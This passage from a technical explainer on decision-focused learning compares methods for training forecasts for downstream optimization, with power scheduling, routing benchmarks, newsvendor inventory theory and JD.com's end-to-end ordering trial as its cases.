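The best output is now $\hat y / (2\gamma)$ until it reaches a limit. With $\gamma = 0.5$, this is the earlier generator problem with a lower limit added, and the gradient is 1 for forecasts between 0 and 5. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the gradient is 5, but only for forecasts between 0 and 1. A smaller $\gamma$ therefore keeps the problem closer to the original but gives a usable gradient over a narrower range of forecasts.

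Wilder and colleagues prove that the smoothed decision is differentiable almost everywhere. It is worse than the best decision on the original objective by at most $\gamma$ times the squared diameter of the feasible set. In the example, this bound is $25\gamma$, which is 12.5 for $\gamma = 0.5$ and 2.5 for $\gamma = 0.1$.

After training, they drop the penalty so that the optimizer returns whole decisions, such as a complete route instead of a mixture of two. The optimizer used in training therefore differs from the one used afterwards. For a forecast of 1 with $\gamma = 0.5$, the output is 1 in training and 5 in use. Good decisions in training don't guarantee good ones afterwards, so the repair needs testing in practice.

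One of their tests used a citation network of 2,708 scientific papers, split into 27 groups of about 100. In each group, the model used the words in the papers to predict which ones were linked by a citation. The optimizer then matched papers on one side of the group with papers on the other to get as many true links as possible. A two-layer network trained for decision quality found 6.15 true links on average, against 3.49 for the same network trained for accuracy and 3.66 for a random forest. A one-layer network trained for decision quality found only 2.50, about the same as random pairing (2.45) and no better than the same network trained for accuracy (2.99). The simpler network apparently couldn't extract enough from the words for either kind of training to help.

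### What the 2017 experiment found

Over 10 runs on the PJM data, the decision-trained network's schedules incurred a 38.6% lower penalty than the accuracy-trained network's. This percentage is for the total penalty, not the decision loss.

Donti and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy. They still trained on squared error but periodically gave more weight to the observations that had led to costly schedules. The decision-trained network's costs were 8.6% lower than this model's. Together the two percentages imply that reweighting alone cut costs by about a third, which is most of the saving, without any gradient through the optimizer. But the reweighted model's results varied greatly from run to run, and the method works only when the modeller can assign a separate cost to each decision.

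A third alternative, a network that mapped the inputs directly to a schedule, failed to learn the ramp limit and performed poorly even when its violations were not counted. An optimizer in the pipeline keeps every schedule within the limit, whatever the forecast.

The network trained for accuracy had the lowest forecast error, as expected. Donti and colleagues plotted the difference but did not state its size. On their conference poster, they called that network's predictions "objectively" better, and the quotation marks are theirs.

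The researchers got weaker results for a battery that buys and sells electricity over 24 hours, using six years of price data. Decision training gave a lower average cost in all four settings, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Its costs varied less between runs, which they attributed to hedging against price spikes.

### Predicting a whole distribution

Donti's network could move the centre of a normal distribution but not change its shape. Many later methods give the optimizer a single value rather than a distribution. *Diffusion-DFL* (Zhao, Yeh and colleagues, ICLR 2026) instead uses a model that can represent almost any distribution.

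For some problems, no single forecast value leads to the best decision. In a simplified version of their example, a factory makes $z$ units of a product, up to 2. Each unit earns 1 with probability 0.8 and loses 1 with probability 0.2. The factory's cost is $e^{-yz}$, where $y$ is the profit per unit. This makes it averse to risk, because large losses raise the cost far more than large gains lower it. The optimizer makes 2 units for any positive forecast of $y$, at an average cost of 1.59, and none for any negative forecast, at a cost of 1. The best choice is 0.69 units, at an average cost of 0.80, but no single forecast leads to it, however long the model is trained. Yeh (2025), in *Diffusion DFL*, a blog post on the method, proves that optimizing for a single predicted outcome can be suboptimal even when the predictive model is perfect.

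A normal distribution with the right mean and variance would lead to 0.94 units and a cost of 0.82. So in this example, most of the benefit comes from representing uncertainty at all, and only a little from getting the distribution's shape right.

Diffusion models, which also power image generators, start from random noise and remove it step by step until a realistic sample remains. Zhao and colleagues use one to generate 25 possible days of demand, and the optimizer picks the schedule with the lowest average cost across them. The KKT equations stay the same except that they contain averages over the samples. (An earlier method, Gen-DFL, also generated samples but with a more restricted type of network.)

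The new difficulty is finding how the samples change with the model's parameters. Differentiating through every denoising step took 60.75 GB of memory. A second method uses less memory. It makes each sample more or less likely according to how that sample affects the schedule's cost, and uses the diffusion model's ordinary training loss as a stand-in for the sample's log-probability. The paper's introduction says this method used 0.13 GB, and Georgia Tech repeated the figure in its announcement. In a later chart, however, 0.13 GB appears to be the memory used by the two-stage model, while the second method used 0.83 GB with 10 samples and 3.5 GB with 50. That is still a large saving, and the schedules cost only 1 to 2% more than those produced by differentiating through every step.

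Zhao and colleagues tested the method on Donti's scheduling problem, using the same penalties and ramp limit, with more than eight years of PJM data. The table shows the root mean squared error (RMSE) of the forecasts and the cost of the schedules, averaged over 10 runs. In the decision-trained rows, the normal distribution and the diffusion model were trained with the full gradient.

| Forecast | Trained for | RMSE | Cost |
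|---|---|---|---|
| Single value | accuracy | 0.120 | 41.2 |
| Single value | decisions | 4.997 | 4.32 |
| Normal distribution | accuracy | 0.117 | 5.58 |
| Normal distribution | decisions | 4.525 | 3.72 |
| Diffusion model | accuracy | 0.147 | 7.90 |
| Diffusion model | decisions | 3.141 | 3.15 |

Decision training lowered the cost for every type of forecast. The 90% reduction for single-value forecasts is misleading, because an accurate single forecast has no safety margin and so leads to frequent shortages. Switching to a normal distribution removes most of that cost without decision training. The fairest comparison with Donti's 2017 result uses the normal distribution, for which decision training cut the cost by 33%, close to Donti's 38.6%. The more flexible diffusion model cost 15% less than the normal distribution when both were decision-trained, but did worse when both were trained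 for accuracy.

Errors were 21 to 42 times as large after decision training. A safety margin can't explain errors this large. If the schedule had followed the decision-trained single-value forecast, with its RMSE of 5, the squared term alone would have added an average of 12.5 an hour to the cost, assuming both columns use the same units. The reported cost is only 4.32, so the schedules must have followed demand far more closely than the forecasts did. The ramp limit may be the reason. The optimizer smooths out any jump of more than 0.4, so a forecast can swing widely from hour to hour and still produce a sensible schedule. The ramp limit wouldn't protect an operator who used the same forecast for another purpose, such as buying fuel.

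Zhao and colleagues also trained a network to output a schedule directly, ignoring the ramp limit. Its schedules cost 4.44, less than those of any accuracy-trained model but more than those of all the decision-trained ones.

Researchers still differentiate the KKT conditions for energy problems. *Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty* (2026) does this to train forecasts of demand and solar power for a microgrid, a small local power network. Compared with training on squared error, the method cut operating costs by 3.78% in normal conditions and by 30.60% when the connection to the main grid was constrained, and it nearly eliminated forced power cuts. A plausible reason for the difference is that a well-connected microgrid can cover most forecasting mistakes by importing power. The main practical obstacle is computation. *Decision-Focused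 Scenario Generation and Selection for Efficient and Robust Grid Dispatch* (2026), which extends decision training to several kinds of generative model, notes that training typically requires solving the scheduling problem repeatedly.

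## Training methods compared on shared test problems

Elmachtoub and Grigas, Donti and colleagues, and Wilder and colleagues each tested their methods on different problems, so their results are hard to compare. Mandi and colleagues therefore ran ten decision-focused methods and the two-stage pipeline on the same seven problems.

### The seven problems

Two of the problems, finding routes on the 5×5 grid and choosing a portfolio with a cap on risk, come from the original SPO+ experiments and use simulated data. A third is finding routes across maps from the computer game Warcraft II, where a neural network predicts from an image of the terrain how hard each tile is to cross. The scheduling problem is to assign 10, 15 or 20 tasks to three machines a day ahead at the lowest electricity cost, using real half-hourly prices from the Irish market. The knapsack problem uses the same prices to set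 the values of 48 items, only some of which fit.

The matching problem is Wilder's citation task with added rules on how many pairs must come from the same field and how many from different fields. In subset selection, the model learns to choose the top fifth of a simulated list by training on examples of correct picks.

The usual measure is the decision loss divided by the lowest possible cost, averaged over the test cases. This fails for portfolios because the best choice is to hold nothing when every asset loses money, which makes the divisor zero. Mandi and colleagues therefore report the undivided decision loss for portfolios, and they count wrong picks for subset selection. They tuned every method, including the two-stage pipeline, for the lowest decision loss on separate validation data, then ran each one ten times from different random starting points.

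### Perturbation, ranking and fitted losses

The ten methods include SPO+ and two that differentiate through a smoothed optimizer, one using Wilder's quadratic term and the other a logarithmic penalty. The remaining seven either perturb the forecast or rank feasible solutions.

Perturbation methods add random noise to the forecast several times, solve the problem each time and average the decisions. The average changes smoothly with the forecast, even though individual decisions change abruptly. In the two-road example, suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.2. Raising the forecast for the uncertain road from 0.9 to 0.95 then increases the share of draws in which the fixed road is chosen from about 31% to about 40%. This lowers the average cost, so the gradient is no longer zero. The Fenchel–Young loss uses this average to raise the forecast costs of roads that appear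 more often in the noisy solutions than in the best route in hindsight. I-MLE compares the noisy solution with the one obtained after also adding a multiple of the actual costs to the forecast. DBB makes the same comparison without noise. Less noise keeps the smoothed problem closer to the real one but makes the gradient estimates more erratic.

Ranking methods keep a pool of feasible solutions found so far and train the model to put them in the right order. For example, if the pool has three routes with actual costs of 10, 12 and 15, the pairwise loss is zero when the forecast makes the first route cheaper than each of the others by a set margin. With a margin of 1, forecasts of 3, 4 and 100 give zero loss. The pairwise-difference loss is zero only if the forecast gaps match the actual ones, as they do with forecasts of 20, 22 and 25. A listwise loss compares the whole ordering, and a contrastive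 loss called MAP compares the best route only with the pooled route that has the lowest forecast cost. Calculating these losses doesn't require a solver. The pool starts with the best solution for each training example, and the solver adds new ones for a random 5% of forecasts.

Locally optimized decision losses (LODL), which Shah and colleagues introduced in 2022, replace the decision loss with a function fitted to samples of it. For each training example, they generate many forecasts near the true costs, run the optimizer on each and record the decision loss. They then fit a simple convex function to these points and train the predictor on that. All the solver calls come before training, but there can be many. With 1,000 samples for each of 1,000 examples, LODL needs a million calls, whereas 100 passes of SPO+ through the same examples need about 100,000. The function is also fitted only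 near the true costs, and a misspecified model's forecasts may be far from them. A 2024 successor, Efficient Global Losses (EGL), needs fewer samples and, according to Mandi and colleagues, approximates the decision loss well further from the true costs. Mandi and colleagues' benchmark includes neither LODL nor EGL. *Scalable Decision Focused Learning via Online Trainable Surrogates* (2025) describes a related loss estimator, which can be trained during the main training run and replaces most of the solver calls.

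### Which methods led

| Problem | Leading methods | Comparison with the two-stage pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Grid routes | two-stage at degree 1; I-MLE at 4; Fenchel–Young at 6 and 8 | all worse at degree 1, all but one better at degree 8 |
| Portfolio | SPO+, MAP, both pairwise losses | SPO+ slightly better except at degree 1; four methods worse |
| Warcraft routes | listwise, SPO+, MAP | all much better |
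| Scheduling | SPO+, MAP, Fenchel–Young, I-MLE | listwise and pairwise worse |
| Knapsack | quadratic repair, DBB | SPO+ and I-MLE also better; ranking losses poor |
| Matching | I-MLE, quadratic repair | most methods little better in two of three versions |
| Subset selection | most about equal | not tested |

No method was best on every problem. SPO+ was the most dependable, though it often finished second or third, and MAP was nearly as consistent. The quadratic repair led on some problems but did badly on scheduling, probably because letting the solver split tasks into fractions changes that problem too much.

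Decision-focused training beat the two-stage pipeline most clearly on the Warcraft maps, and by a wider margin on larger maps. Mandi and colleagues explain that a larger map has more tiles, so the same level of forecast error is more likely to change some part of the route.

Decision-focused training gave little or no gain on several problems. The two-stage pipeline was best on the grid at degree 1, where a linear model can match the true average costs. It also did very well on portfolios, where DBB, I-MLE, the Fenchel–Young loss and the quadratic repair all did worse. Mandi and colleagues suspect that these four methods don't suit the curved risk limit. In matching, every method's decision loss was above 80% of the best achievable value, so even the best methods missed most of the links. The survey also describes an earlier delivery-route study by some of the same researchers, in which decision-focused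 training gave no advantage. They attributed this to having fewer than 200 training examples.

### How large the gaps were

Mandi and colleagues show the gaps in box plots, not as numbers. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (Wan and Liu, 2026) gives numbers for the same grid problem, with costs from the same formula up to a change of scale. The table shows the total decision loss as a percentage of the lowest possible total cost, for linear models trained on 800 observations, averaged over 20 trials. The last row gives the training time averaged over the five degrees.

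| Degree | Squared error | SPO+ | Fenchel–Young | DBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.7 | 15.8 | 16.2 | 20.3 |
| 2 | 10.7 | 10.8 | 10.9 | 18.5 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 24.3 |
| 6 | 13.3 | 8.3 | 8.1 | 28.4 |
| 8 | 22.4 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 40.9 |
| Training time | 6 s | 521 s | 701 s | 1,014 s |

Most of the 15.7% at degree 1 is unavoidable, because each cost includes a random factor that is impossible to predict. At degree 8, SPO+ cuts the decision loss by more than half. But the total cost of the trips falls by less, about 10% at degree 8 and 1% at degree 4.

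DBB's results depend heavily on tuning. It beat the two-stage pipeline at degree 8 in the survey, but here its loss is nearly twice the pipeline's. DBB has a setting that controls how strongly the actual costs shift the forecast. Mandi and colleagues tuned this setting and chose 0.1 at degree 8, whereas Wan and Liu fixed it at 100.

On portfolios, Wan and Liu found much smaller differences between the methods. With 1,600 observations at degree 1, the loss was 0.85% for squared error and 0.87% for SPO+. At degree 7, it was 0.52% for squared error and 0.46% for SPO+. The curved risk limit reduces the effect of forecast errors, so decision-focused training has less room to improve on squared error.

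### A solver call at every step

The extra training time comes mainly from the solver, which most methods call for every training example on every pass through the data. In the survey's scheduling problem, SPO+, DBB, I-MLE and the Fenchel–Young loss took almost 100 times as long per pass as the two-stage pipeline. The ranking losses and MAP fell in between, because they called the solver for only 5% of forecasts.

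The hardest scheduling instance takes 0.1 seconds to solve, so 100 passes through 1,000 such instances would take nearly three hours. Tuning multiplies this time because training is repeated for each combination of settings. The survey's grid had 8 combinations for SPO+, which has only a learning rate to tune, and 576 for I-MLE. Dropping the whole-number requirement during training can reduce the solving time. According to the survey, an earlier study found that this greatly sped up SPO+ without noticeably worse decisions, though it may not work on problems where the fractional solution is very different from the whole-number one.

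*A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (Rodriguez-Diaz, Bansak and Paulson, 2025) proposes a dual-guided loss that requires only occasional calls to the solver. It is for problems that require choosing one option from each of several groups under shared limits, such as assigning refugees to towns with limited places. Solving such a problem also gives a price for each limit, which is the multiplier $\lambda$ from the generator example. Suppose a refugee's forecast score is 0.7 in town A and 0.6 in town B, and a place in A has a price of 0.2. Subtracting the price reduces A's score to 0.5, so the refugee goes to B.

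While the prices stay fixed, each choice is a simple comparison, which the softmax function turns into smooth probabilities for training. If the solver updates the prices only every 20 passes, training needs about a twentieth as many solver calls as SPO+. On simulated refugee matching and the Irish knapsack data, this loss reached good decisions far sooner than SPO+ or the quadratic repair. The quadratic repair eventually did slightly better on the larger problems, but took roughly 100 times as long.

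PEAR, from Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, still solves the problem at every step but makes the gradient cheaper. Lee and colleagues prove that for problems with curvature, the gradient of the decision loss is the forecast error with its irrelevant part removed:

$$\nabla_{\hat c}\,\text{loss} = P_H(\hat c - c)$$

The matrix $P_H$ rescales the error by the curvature of the objective, then keeps only the directions in which the decision can move without breaking a binding constraint. For example, suppose two generators with equal curvature must produce a fixed total, and the forecasts of their unit costs are too high by 3 and 1. The shared error of 2 doesn't affect how they split the total, so the projection removes it and leaves +1 and −1. Ordinary squared-error training would penalize the shared error as well.

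The formula holds only while the same constraints stay binding. Computing it requires solving one small system of equations, without differentiating through the solver. Linear problems have no curvature, so PEAR adds some artificially. Lee and colleagues report that in most settings PEAR led to better decisions than the methods they compared it with, and trained faster.

### Training without a solver

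Other methods remove the solver from the training loop altogether. *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems* (Berden, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a corner of a linear program's feasible set is optimal if no neighbouring corner is better. Before training, its method, LAVA, finds the neighbours of each decision that was best in hindsight. During training, it uses only multiplication and addition to compute a penalty for every neighbour that would be better than that decision under the forecast, or almost as good.

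They tested it on random linear programs, a knapsack problem with 300 items whose values come from California house prices, and the 5×5 grid. Each cell below gives the decision loss as a percentage of total cost, then the training time. NCE is similar to MAP, but it compares the best solution with every other solution in the pool.

| Method | Random programs | Knapsack | Grid routes |
|---|---|---|---|
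| Squared error | 13.6%, under 0.1 s | 10.3%, under 0.1 s | 14.4%, under 0.1 s |
| SPO+ | 1.5%, 180 s | 8.2%, 303 s | 5.2%, 19 s |
| Fenchel–Young | 1.7%, 106 s | 8.2%, 581 s | 5.5%, 30 s |
| NCE | 2.5%, 8 s | 15.9%, 16 s | 15.1%, 0.6 s |
| LAVA | 1.6%, 6 s | 8.6%, 10 s | 6.0%, 13 s |

LAVA came close to SPO+ in decision quality on the first two problems and took about a thirtieth of the time. It saved little time on the grid, where many sets of equations describe the same corner, so finding its neighbours takes longer. NCE was also fast, but on two of the three problems its decisions were worse than those from squared error. The gain from decision-focused training was smallest on the real house prices, at about two percentage points.

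These times depend on when training stops. Berden and colleagues measure the time until the model reaches its best validation result, whereas Wan and Liu run 100 passes for every method. This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies' times for SPO+ on the grid, 19 seconds in one and around 520 in the other, though the studies also used different data and computers.

Wan and Liu's own loss, WISE, doesn't need a solver even before training. It uses the fact that the scale of a forecast doesn't affect the decision, and that multiplying the actual costs by a positive number multiplies the decision loss by the same amount. WISE therefore scales each observed cost vector $c$ to length 1 and weights its squared error by the original length:

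$$\ell_{\text{WISE}}(\hat c, c) = \|c\| \cdot \left\| \hat c - \frac{c}{\|c\|} \right\|^2$$

Costs of 3 and 4 form a vector of length 5, so the target is (0.6, 0.8) with a weight of 5. Costs of 30 and 40 have the same target with a weight of 50. Given unlimited data and an unrestricted model, the best forecast is the average cost vector divided by the average length. This forecast leads to the right decision without the symmetric cost distribution that SPO+ needs. But the average length can change with the context, so the outputs are not travel times in a fixed unit.

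WISE took about as long to train as squared error. On the grid at degree 8, with 800 observations, its decision loss was 14.5%, compared with 22.4% for squared error, 12.4% for LAVA and 10.6% for SPO+. WISE therefore achieved about two-thirds of SPO+'s improvement over squared error, although its formula contains no information about the route decision. This is probably because it gives less weight than squared error to days with very high costs. The result supports the earlier suspicion that part of SPO+'s lead at high degrees comes from squared error's sensitivity to outliers. The remaining third of the improvement is better evidence that training on the decision itself helps.

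### What the test problems leave out

The survey's seven test problems are less varied than their applications suggest. All have a linear objective and constraints that are known in advance. Each decision is also independent of the others, whereas a warehouse's order today affects what it needs tomorrow. Five of the problems use a linear predictive model, partly because Mandi and colleagues wanted imperfect forecasts, which favour decision-focused training.

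Much of the data is also artificial, so the gains may not carry over to practice. The grid, portfolio and subset problems are fully simulated, and the Warcraft costs come from a game. The scheduling, knapsack and matching problems use real records, but the knapsack weights are invented and the knapsack values include added noise.

Six of the seven problems also provide full feedback, meaning that the cost or value of every option is known afterwards. The seventh, subset selection, provides only the decision that was best in hindsight, which is all that LAVA and the Fenchel–Young loss need. A delivery company with only its own vans' records has partial feedback, because it never learns the travel times on roads the vans didn't take. It couldn't use those records to calculate squared error, SPO+ or WISE for the whole network, and it wouldn't normally know the best decision in hindsight either.

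## Stocking inventory: going from data straight to an order

Forecasting the right averages is enough for the linear objectives in those test problems. But when ordering stock, a shortage and a surplus rarely cost the same, so even a perfect forecast of average demand can lead to the wrong order.

### The newsvendor problem

The standard example is a newspaper seller who orders the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Let $b$ be the cost of each unit of demand that the seller can't meet, and $h$ the cost of each unit left over. For an order $q$ and demand $D$, the day's cost is

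$$C(q, D) = b\,[D-q]_+ + h\,[q-D]_+$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ again counts only positive amounts.

To find the best order, suppose the seller has settled on $q$ units and considers adding one more. If demand turns out to be higher than $q$, the extra unit saves $b$. Otherwise it costs $h$. Let $F(q)$ be the probability that demand is at most $q$. The extra unit is worth ordering as long as $b(1-F(q))$ is greater than $hF(q)$, so the seller should stop where the two are equal:

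$$F(q^*) = \frac{b}{b+h}$$

The best order is therefore a quantile of demand, the level that demand stays at or below with a given probability. If a shortage costs 3 per unit and a surplus costs 1, that probability is 3/4. If demand is also equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, the best order is 75.

| Order | Average surplus | Average shortage | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 50 |
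| 75 | 28.1 | 3.1 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 42 |

Ordering the average demand, 50, costs a third more than ordering 75.

Suppose the seller trains a demand model on this cost and orders whatever it forecasts. With no other information, the model learns to forecast 75. That is the right order, but demand averages 50 and falls below 75 on three days out of four. Anyone who read the forecast as average demand would overestimate it by 50%. If the cost of a shortage rose to 9, a retrained model would forecast 90, even though demand hadn't changed.

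The model's output is still a forecast of demand if it is labeled as a quantile. Statisticians use the same loss to estimate quantiles, a method called quantile regression. A user can test a 75% quantile by checking whether demand stayed at or below it on about 75% of days. The order can be tested as a forecast because the two are the same number here, unlike in route-finding, where many forecasts lead to the same route.

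### Learning the order from past data

In practice, the seller doesn't know the distribution of demand, but has a record of the demand on past days and the context of each day, such as the weather and the day of the week. Prescriptive analytics is the general name for methods that turn such data into a recommended decision, whereas predictive analytics produces only a forecast.

Ban and Rudin (2019), in *The Big Data Newsvendor*, propose two ways to go from data straight to an order. The first makes the order a weighted sum of the context features and chooses the weights that would have given the lowest average cost on past days. Finding these weights is a linear program and doesn't require a separate model of demand.

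The second method weights each past day by how closely its context resembles today's. Suppose past demands of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 have weights of 35%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 5%. The seller adds the weights, starting from the lowest demand, until the total reaches the target of 75%. The totals are 35%, 65% and 85%, so the order is 60. With equal weights it would be 80. Ordering the weighted average demand of 44 would cost 38.4 on average under the original weights, compared with 32 for ordering 60.

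Ban and Rudin prove that ignoring the context can keep orders wrong however much data there is. If a shop is busier at weekends and the owner pools all the days, the order will be too large on weekdays and too small at weekends. But using many features can lead to overfitting. For the first method, their bound on the gap between the cost in training and the cost on new days is proportional to the number of features divided by the square root of the number of observations, so doubling the features requires four times as much data to keep the same bound. They also give a version that penalises large weights, which limits overfitting.

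They tested the methods on nurse staffing, using a year of patient counts from the emergency room of a large British teaching hospital. They assumed one nurse for every five patients and set the cost of being a nurse short at 2.5 times the cost of having one too many, because agency nurses earn about 2.5 times the regular wage. The target is then the 71% quantile. (An agency nurse costs only 1.5 wages more than the regular nurse she replaces, which would put the target at 60%.)

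On unseen data, the best version of the first method cut costs by 23% and the best version of the second by 24%, or about £46,600 a year, compared with staffing by day of the week. Ban and Rudin describe that baseline as common practice. The new methods also took the time of day into account, so some of the saving may come from knowing the hour. The result is good evidence for using context, but it doesn't show whether merging the forecast with the decision helped.

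### Weighting past cases under constraints

The sorting trick works for one product with no limit on the order. Bertsimas and Kallus (2014), in *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics*, extend the idea of weighting past cases to almost any cost and any set of feasible decisions. Given today's context $x$, their method chooses the decision

$$\hat z(x) \in \arg\min_{z \in \mathcal Z} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i(x)\, c(z; y_i)$$

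where $y_i$ is what happened in past case $i$, $c(z; y_i)$ is what decision $z$ would have cost in that case, and $w_i(x)$ is the weight of the case. $\mathcal Z$ is the set of feasible decisions.

The weights can come from several forecasting methods. The simplest gives equal weight to the $k$ past cases most similar to today's and none to the rest. A decision tree sorts cases into groups by applying a series of tests to the context, and the past cases in the same group as today's share the weight equally. A random forest averages these weights over many trees, so a past case gets more weight if it is often in the same group as today's.

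Bertsimas and Kallus build the trees for forecast accuracy. They considered splitting the cases by decision cost instead, but found that this would take too much computation for all but the simplest problems. Their method is therefore still a two-stage pipeline, but it gives the optimizer a distribution of outcomes instead of a single value.

In a simulation with 5 warehouses serving 12 locations, the weighting methods kept approaching the best possible cost as the data grew. A policy that ignored the context and one that used a random forest's single best guess of demand both stopped improving well above that cost. With fewer than about 64 observations, however, most of the weighting methods did worse than the policy that ignored the context. Bertsimas and Kallus prove that several versions of the weighting methods converge to the best decisions under mild conditions. They have no such proof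 for the versions based on trees or random forests, although both converged in the simulation.

### The coefficient of prescriptiveness

To measure how much the context helps, Bertsimas and Kallus define a coefficient of prescriptiveness:

$$P = 1 - \frac{\text{cost of the policy} - \text{cost with perfect foresight}}{\text{cost ignoring the context} - \text{cost with perfect foresight}}$$

A policy scores 0 if it only matches the best decision that ignores the context, and 1 if it matches perfect foresight. The measure is modelled on $R^2$, the share of the variance that a forecast explains, but the two can differ. In the newsvendor example, perfect foresight costs nothing and the best order that ignores the context costs 37.5 on average. Suppose the seller learns each morning whether demand will be in the lower or upper half of its range. Halving the range lowers the best average cost to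 18.75, so $P$ is 0.5, while $R^2$ is 0.75. If the seller instead orders the average demand for that half, 25 or 75, the cost is 25 and $P$ is only 0.33. Ordering the overall average of 50 every day gives a $P$ of −0.33.

Researchers have since used the coefficient to compare policies in energy trading, capacity planning and routing. *Robust Data-driven Prescriptiveness Optimization* (2023) proposes choosing the policy that maximises a cautious version of the coefficient.

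Bertsimas and Kallus's main test used data from a media company that ships about a billion discs a year to some 50,000 shops. The company owns the discs until they sell, and each one costs little to produce and deliver. A surplus mainly wastes shelf space that another title could have used. Orders for different titles therefore depend on one another, so the newsvendor formula can't set them one at a time.

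The company recorded sales but not demand, which is a form of partial feedback. If a shop sold out after 10 copies, its recorded sales were 10, but demand may have been higher. Bertsimas and Kallus correct for this by shifting the weight of a sold-out week to weeks with higher sales. The correction is valid only if the recorded context includes everything about demand that influenced past stock levels.

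They combined four years of the company's records with film ratings, box-office takings and local Google searches for each title, 91 features in all. A random forest trained on these data explained 67% of the variance in first-week sales. They then worked out what their method would have ordered in each of 150 past weeks, using only data from before that week. $P$ averaged 0.88 across nearly 20,000 European shops, so the orders closed 88% of the gap in sales between ignoring the context and having perfect foresight.

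For four shops, Bertsimas and Kallus also report the score of a policy that used only the forest's single forecast for each title. It scored between 0.40 and 0.57, compared with 0.85 to 0.90 for the weighting method. Both used the same features, so the difference comes from how each method turned the data into orders. Some of it may be due to the rule for the single forecasts, which scaled them all by the same factor to fill the shelf. A live trial could also have turned out differently, since the test was a reconstruction in which Bertsimas and Kallus cut each shop's capacity to a quarter so that past sell-outs would hardly affect the scoring.

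### Imitating perfect hindsight at JD.com

The third approach is to train a model that outputs the order itself without running an optimizer. The best-documented case is at JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer, where Qi, Shi and colleagues built such a model and tried it on real orders (*A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning*, 2023).

JD.com's problem is harder than the newsvendor's because stock left over today is still there tomorrow, and suppliers' delivery times vary. Finding the best policy for all possible demands and delivery times would take far too much computation. So Qi and colleagues take past orders, for which demand and delivery dates are now known, and calculate what the best quantity would have been for each. They then train a neural network to output that quantity from what the company knew when it placed the order.

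The best order is simple to calculate in hindsight, when demand is known. Suppose one delivery arrives today and the next in 10 days, and it costs 1 per day to hold a unit and 3 per day to keep a customer waiting. A unit wanted on the eighth day costs 7 to hold until then, or 9 if the customer waits for the next delivery, so the order should include it. A unit wanted on the ninth day would cost 8 to hold but 6 if the customer waits, so the order should leave it out. The best order is therefore the first eight days' demand minus the stock already there. Qi and colleagues prove that each order can be calculated separately in this way.

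However, a network trained to imitate the best order in hindsight may not minimise the average cost. In the newsvendor problem, the best order in hindsight equals the day's demand. A network trained to minimise squared error would therefore learn to order the average demand, 50, instead of 75. A loss that penalises shortfalls three times as heavily as excesses would lead it to order 75. Liu notes that, in general, guarantees for such methods depend heavily on how well the training loss matches the decision loss.

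The network has one part for demand and another for delivery times, and both feed into a final part that produces the order. The first two parts also output forecasts, and training gives a small weight to their accuracy. Qi and colleagues say that these forecasts speed up training and help staff investigate a strange order. But the order isn't calculated from the forecasts by a fixed formula, so a sensible demand forecast doesn't guarantee a sensible order.

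Before the live trial, they compared the model with other methods on 24,333 food products, using 30 days of orders for training and the next 30 for testing. The model's costs were 23% above the lowest possible in hindsight. Two pipelines that forecast with the same kinds of network, then chose orders in a separate step, had costs 36% and 38% above that minimum. The model's costs were about 9% lower than the better pipeline's. Both pipelines simplified the ordering step, for example by treating the forecast delivery time as certain, so a better optimizer might have narrowed the gap.

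The model also needed a lot of data. When Qi and colleagues trained it on only 60% of the products, its costs rose to 38% above the minimum, slightly higher than the costs of both pipelines trained on all the data.

### The field experiment

The live trial ran from 30 March to 30 April 2020 in 12 distribution centres and covered tea sets, baking supplies and other dry foods. The new model placed the orders for 1,052 products, or 6,097 combinations of product and centre. JD.com's existing system handled the rest, forecasting demand and delivery times with machine learning and then calculating an order.

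Marketing and retail teams volunteered the products, so the assignment was not random. To make the comparison fairer, Qi and colleagues picked a control group of equal size from the remaining combinations, with similar demand and delivery times. They also compared both groups with the previous month, when the existing system placed all the orders.

| Measure | New model, month before | New model, trial | Control, month before | Control, trial |
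|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding cost | 688 | 598 | 787 | 810 |
| Stockout cost | 881 | 496 | 888 | 1,028 |
| Total cost | 1,569 | 1,095 | 1,674 | 1,837 |
| Days of stock held | 16.4 | 18.6 | 16.4 | 20.4 |
| Share of days out of stock | 24% | 17% | 22% | 26% |

During the trial, total cost was 40% lower in the group using the new model than in the control group. Some of that difference existed before the trial, and the control group's costs also rose during it. If the first group's costs had risen by the same amount, they would have reached 1,732, so by this estimate the model reduced them by 37%.

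This estimate assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. That is uncertain, because China's economy was recovering from the first wave of COVID-19, and teams that volunteer their products may manage them more carefully. In a three-month run on JD.com's own inventory simulator, the same model had saved 9% against the existing system. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the products and dates differed, but the gap is a reason not to expect savings of 40% elsewhere. The trial compared two complete systems, so it can't show how much of the saving came from removing the separate optimizer. The offline test is better evidence on that point, and its figure was also about 9%.

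JD.com has since adopted an end-to-end inventory system that combines dynamic programming with a neural network, and reports that it has lowered costs.

### What each design allows

The three designs differ in what a planner can check and change afterwards, and this may matter more than a cost difference of a few per cent.

| Design | What a user can inspect | How it handles constraints | If the cost of a shortage changes |
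|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, then optimise | the forecast, against later demand | the optimizer enforces them | rerun the optimizer |
| Weight past cases, then optimise | which past cases counted, and how much | the optimizer enforces them | rerun the optimizer with the same weights |
| Output the order directly | the order, and any extra forecasts | needs an extra step | recalculate the targets and retrain |

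In the example with five past days, raising the cost of a shortage from 3 to 9 moves the target from 75% to 90%. The weights stay the same, but the order rises from 60 to 80. A model that outputs orders directly would keep ordering 60 until someone retrained it, and so would a forecast trained on the old costs, even if an optimizer turned that forecast into an order. The first row of the table therefore holds only for forecasts that are trained for accuracy and include the spread of demand as well as its average.

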